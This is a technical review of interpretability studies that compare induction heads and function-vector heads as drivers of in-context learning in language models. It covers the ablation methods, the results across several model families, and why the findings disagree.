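Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that show a task only through examples. A prompt for antonyms might list "hot: cold" and "tall: short" and end with "early:". The model has to infer the task from the pairs, and that information has to reach the last token, where the model produces its answer. To find the heads that bring it there, they took three steps for each task:

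1. Run the model on many correct prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might come with "short", and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and record the new probability.

A head's average causal effect, which they call the average indirect effect, is the rise in probability between steps 2 and 3:

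**AIE(h) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|Pₜ|) Σₚ [ P(y | p, output of h set to āₜ) − P(y | p) ]**

T is the set of tasks, Pₜ is the set of shuffled prompts for task t, y is the correct answer to prompt p, and āₜ is the head's average output on correct prompts for task t. If restoring a head's average output raises the probability of "late" from 0.20 to 0.23, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.03.

The heads with the highest averages are the function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues took the top 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the top 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They summed these heads' average outputs for one task to get the function vector, and added it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, this raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They tested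 only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector even worked in ordinary sentences, such as one that asks what a word means.

This score comes from an intervention, unlike a prefix-matching score. But it measures how much of the answer a head can restore, which is different from how much the model loses without the head. A backup head could score well even if ablating it alone has no effect.

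Scoring every head takes one patched run per head per prompt. With 26 tasks and 100 prompts per task, a model with 1,024 heads needs about 2.7 million runs. If the prompts have 100 tokens and the model has 6.9 billion parameters, the runs take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or ten hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Llama 2 70B would take about three weeks on the same processor.

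The sweep can be much faster, though, because the patch changes only the last token. The keys and values at all earlier positions stay the same, so a researcher can store and reuse them. Each patched run then processes one token instead of 100, which cuts the arithmetic to about six minutes for the smaller model and five hours for the larger one. The speedup would be smaller on real hardware, but a full sweep for this score still takes much less compute than one that ablates heads at every position.

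### Two scores in twelve models

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using twelve models:

| Family | Parameters | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 48, 144, 384, 128, 384, 1,024, 1,024 |
| GPT-2 | 117M, 345M, 774M, 1.6B | 144, 384, 720, 1,200 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 1,024 |

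They gave every head two scores. The induction score is a prefix-matching score averaged over 1,000 random sequences, and the function-vector score is the average causal effect above. They treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function-vector heads, respectively.

In seven of the twelve models, the two lists had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. For a model with 1,024 heads and 20 on each list, that would be one to three shared heads, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. Function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers.

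However, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the typical induction head ranked about as high on the function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 95th percentile is about 51st place, so the two lists look separate partly because each includes only the top 20 heads. A researcher who ablates the top 10% of heads by induction score will also remove many function-vector heads.

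### Ablating one kind and protecting the other

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by exclusive ablation. To ablate n induction heads, they chose the n heads with the highest induction scores after excluding any head in the top 2% by function-vector score. They chose function-vector heads the same way, excluding the top 2% by induction score. They ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average over their tasks, and compared the results with the intact model and with ablating random heads.

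They measured both kinds of in-context learning. For accuracy from examples, they used 19 tasks that had played no part in choosing the function-vector heads, with ten examples in each prompt. For the other kind, they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, as Olsson and colleagues had done. They present the results as graphs, which show the following:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy from examples | Difference in loss |
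|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, nothing protected | falls more than with random heads | not reported |
| Function-vector heads, nothing protected | falls more than with induction heads, especially in larger models | not reported |
| Induction heads, function-vector heads protected | about the same as with random heads in models above 1B | shrinks more than with function-vector heads in models above 345M |
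| Function-vector heads, induction heads protected | still falls substantially, with a gap that widens in larger models | shrinks less than with induction heads |

In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy. The accuracy results also held when head outputs were replaced with zeros or with the output of another head. Induction heads had a smaller advantage on the difference in loss in larger models.

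This is strong evidence that a model of this size can lose most of its specialised induction heads and still learn from examples about as well as it does after losing the same number of random heads. The test of function-vector heads is less even-handed. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads by their causal effect on answers to prompts with examples, then measured accuracy on the same kind of prompt, whereas they chose induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. The separate test tasks rule out simple overfitting, but the selection still favours function-vector heads, because any head that makes the right answer more likely in such prompts can qualify, whatever it computes.

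The exclusion is also incomplete. It protects only the top 2% of heads for induction, and most function-vector heads rank just below that cutoff, so they are still ablated. Their high rank may mean little, since only a small share of a model's heads attend strongly to earlier matches, but the experiment cannot rule out that some of the damage comes from losing these heads' weaker induction behaviour. In the smallest model, the top 2% is a single head, so the exclusion changes very little.

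### Abstract patterns in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They studied Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads), selecting the top 1% or 3% of heads by prefix-matching score as induction heads. They ablated these heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text, and used random heads from the same layers as controls.

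In their main tasks, the model classifies sequences using meaningless labels. In the repetition task, for example, "X H X H" gets the label "Foo" and "Z E W F" gets "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit with an animal gets one label and a piece of furniture with a profession gets another. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ten examples for two labels and twenty for four. Guessing would give 50% and 25%, respectively.

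| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% induction | Random 1% | Top 3% induction | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, centre-embedding (such as G L O L G) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
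| InternLM, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing only about ten heads lowers Llama's performance on repetition by 31.6 points, which the paper rounds to 32%. Removing about 31 heads lowers it by 39.8 points.

They also tested standard language tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, the model did worse with ten examples than with none. In some cases, such as hate speech detection in Llama, removing induction heads did not reduce the benefit considerably more than removing random heads.

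Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only the attention an induction head would use, from each token to the tokens that came right after similar tokens earlier in the text. Blocking this pattern in the top 1% of Llama's heads lowered repetition accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% from removing the heads. In InternLM, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy more than removing them did, to 61.2% compared with 72.5%.

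They take this as evidence that the heads work by induction. But a prompt in this format ends with a colon, and each earlier colon is followed by an example's label, so induction heads would attend to the labels. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads also attend mainly to the labels. Blocking attention to the labels would disable both kinds of head, so this test cannot separate them.

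### The ablations repeated in October 2026

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues repeated the exclusive ablations. They trained models of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, with 480, 768 and 576 heads respectively. Some were ordinary models. Others were "grown", starting with four layers and gaining more by duplicating some of them during training, or "looped", applying the same block of layers twice in each forward pass.

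In all three 3-billion-parameter models, removing function-vector heads harmed answers based on examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the difference in loss more. Both results agree with Yin and Steinhardt. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type and size, so they cannot say how much the effects would vary between training runs.

They also measured the loss at every position, which reveals a weakness in judging in-context learning by the difference in loss between two positions. With 9% of heads ablated, losing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. The increase from losing induction heads kept growing with position. For example, removing function-vector heads might raise the loss by 0.30 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads might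 raise it by 0.05 and then 0.20. The difference between the positions would stay the same in the first case and shrink by 0.15 nats in the second, even though removing function-vector heads raises the loss at the 500th token more.

Something similar happened in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, where induction heads mattered more for the difference but function-vector heads mattered more for predicting late tokens. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually overtook function-vector heads. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in its original four layers. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends on how its developers built it as well as on its size.

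The choice of where to replace head outputs may exaggerate the contrast between the two measures. In the tests with examples, Kapl and colleagues replaced a head's output only at the end of the prompt and while the model wrote its answer. In the loss tests, they replaced it at every position. Function-vector scores also come from the last token, so the tests with examples intervene at the same position used to identify function-vector heads. They leave intact any information that an induction head prepares earlier in the prompt.

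### Whether the results conflict

Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy from examples, so the two meanings of in-context learning do not explain their disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt. Both studies found that ablating induction heads without protecting function-vector heads does more damage than ablating random heads, and Sabry and Belz found the same. The dispute is over which function of the ablated heads explains the damage.

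Heads that are both induction heads and function-vector heads could explain the 31.6-point drop. If Llama-3-8B has the same overlap as the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, up to one or two of the ten ablated heads would also be function-vector heads. That might be enough, since Bair and colleagues found that a single head accounted for 28 points of mathematics accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. But Crosbie and Shutova did not compute function-vector scores, so this remains a hypothesis. Computing those scores and repeating the ablation with the shared heads left intact would test it directly, and would take hours on one processor.

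The tasks differ too. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the right label always appears in the prompt, so a model can answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, need an answer that is not in the prompt. Induction heads should matter more when copying is enough, and two other studies fit this expectation:

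- *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models recall a list in order. With 50 induction heads ablated, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved to the next item fell from 0.98 to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after ablating random heads.
- *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above it. The same number of other heads had little effect.

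Neither of these protected function-vector heads from ablation, so some of the damage could again come from heads of both kinds. This seems less likely to be the whole explanation in the list experiment, because recalling the next item is almost exactly what an induction head does.

The number of heads removed can also reverse the conclusion. For word pairs with two labels, ablating 1% of Llama's heads lowered performance by 3.2 points, which suggests that induction heads hardly matter, but ablating 3% lowered it by 30.0. The next 20 heads may have compensated for the loss of the first ten, or some of them may normally contribute to the task. In the list experiment, ablating one induction head made little difference, and the effect differed from that of ablating random heads only when ten were removed. A result from one fixed percentage is therefore weak evidence about either kind of head,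 and ablating more heads makes the two kinds harder to separate.

Finally, no model appears in both studies. Yin and Steinhardt tested models with up to 7 billion parameters and did not test Llama 3, in which several heads share keys and values. Crosbie and Shutova say they do not know how this sharing affects induction heads.

### How separate the two kinds are

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models and found that many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the induction score of one head in layer 8 rose first, then fell as its function-vector score rose. They found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

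Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations for why some function-vector heads start with high induction scores that later fall. One is that induction is an early version of the function-vector mechanism, which replaces it once it works better. The other is that these heads carry out both mechanisms, and their induction scores fall because they attend to more kinds of thing. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first because ablating function-vector heads without high induction scores still hurts in-context learning. They acknowledge that it does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

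The one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because function-vector heads appear much later in training and so had far less time to change into induction heads. Şahin and colleagues' model with weakened copying still learned tasks from examples, which is also some evidence that induction is not a necessary first stage.

The distinction also depends on defining induction as literal matching. Some heads match abstract patterns instead, such as a rule that the third item in a sequence repeats the first. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these "symbolic induction" heads largely overlap with function-vector heads (r = 0.82), and tests the connection in Google's Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector for this rule raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. Ablating seven symbolic induction heads reduced that to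 65%, and ablating nine heads that retrieve the required item reduced it to 13%. For a second rule, in which the third item repeats the second, ablating the symbolic induction heads left accuracy at 89%. The vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs other heads to find the right item in the prompt. Asking which kind of head "drives" in-context learning can therefore be misleading when an answer needs both steps.

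Some heads that carry task information lower accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how much their direct contribution to the answer depended on the examples' labels. Some of these heads ("writers") supported the right label, and others ("cancellers") suppressed it. Ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task.

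In Pythia-410M on one task, removing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25 nats, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. The model was right only 54.6% of the time with two possible labels, so it had barely learned the task. Still, the result shows that active heads can seem to have no effect when they are ablated together. Cancellation could also explain why the protected induction-head ablations did no more damage than random ones, but neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Kapl and colleagues tested for it.

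### What the 2022 correlation could not distinguish

Olsson and colleagues were right that induction heads affect the difference in loss they measured. Exclusive ablation in models of up to 7 billion parameters confirms that this difference depends more on induction heads than on function-vector heads.

But that measure could not show which heads the models would later use to learn tasks from examples, because function-vector heads form long after the measure jumps. In the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, the measure even fell during training while answers based on examples improved. It fell because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones.

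The correlation also could not separate two functions of the same head, such as matching earlier tokens and carrying task information. Bansal and colleagues found that important heads overlapped with induction heads in OPT-66B, but they had no function-vector scores to compare, so their result has the same limitation.

The exclusive ablations count against the claim that induction heads contribute most to accuracy from examples, at least in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The claim is probably wrong for larger models too, because the gap in favour of function-vector heads widened with size in Yin and Steinhardt's models. This is again an extrapolation from smaller models, since neither they nor Kapl and colleagues ran exclusive ablations in a model as large as the 13-billion-parameter one that the original argument centred on.
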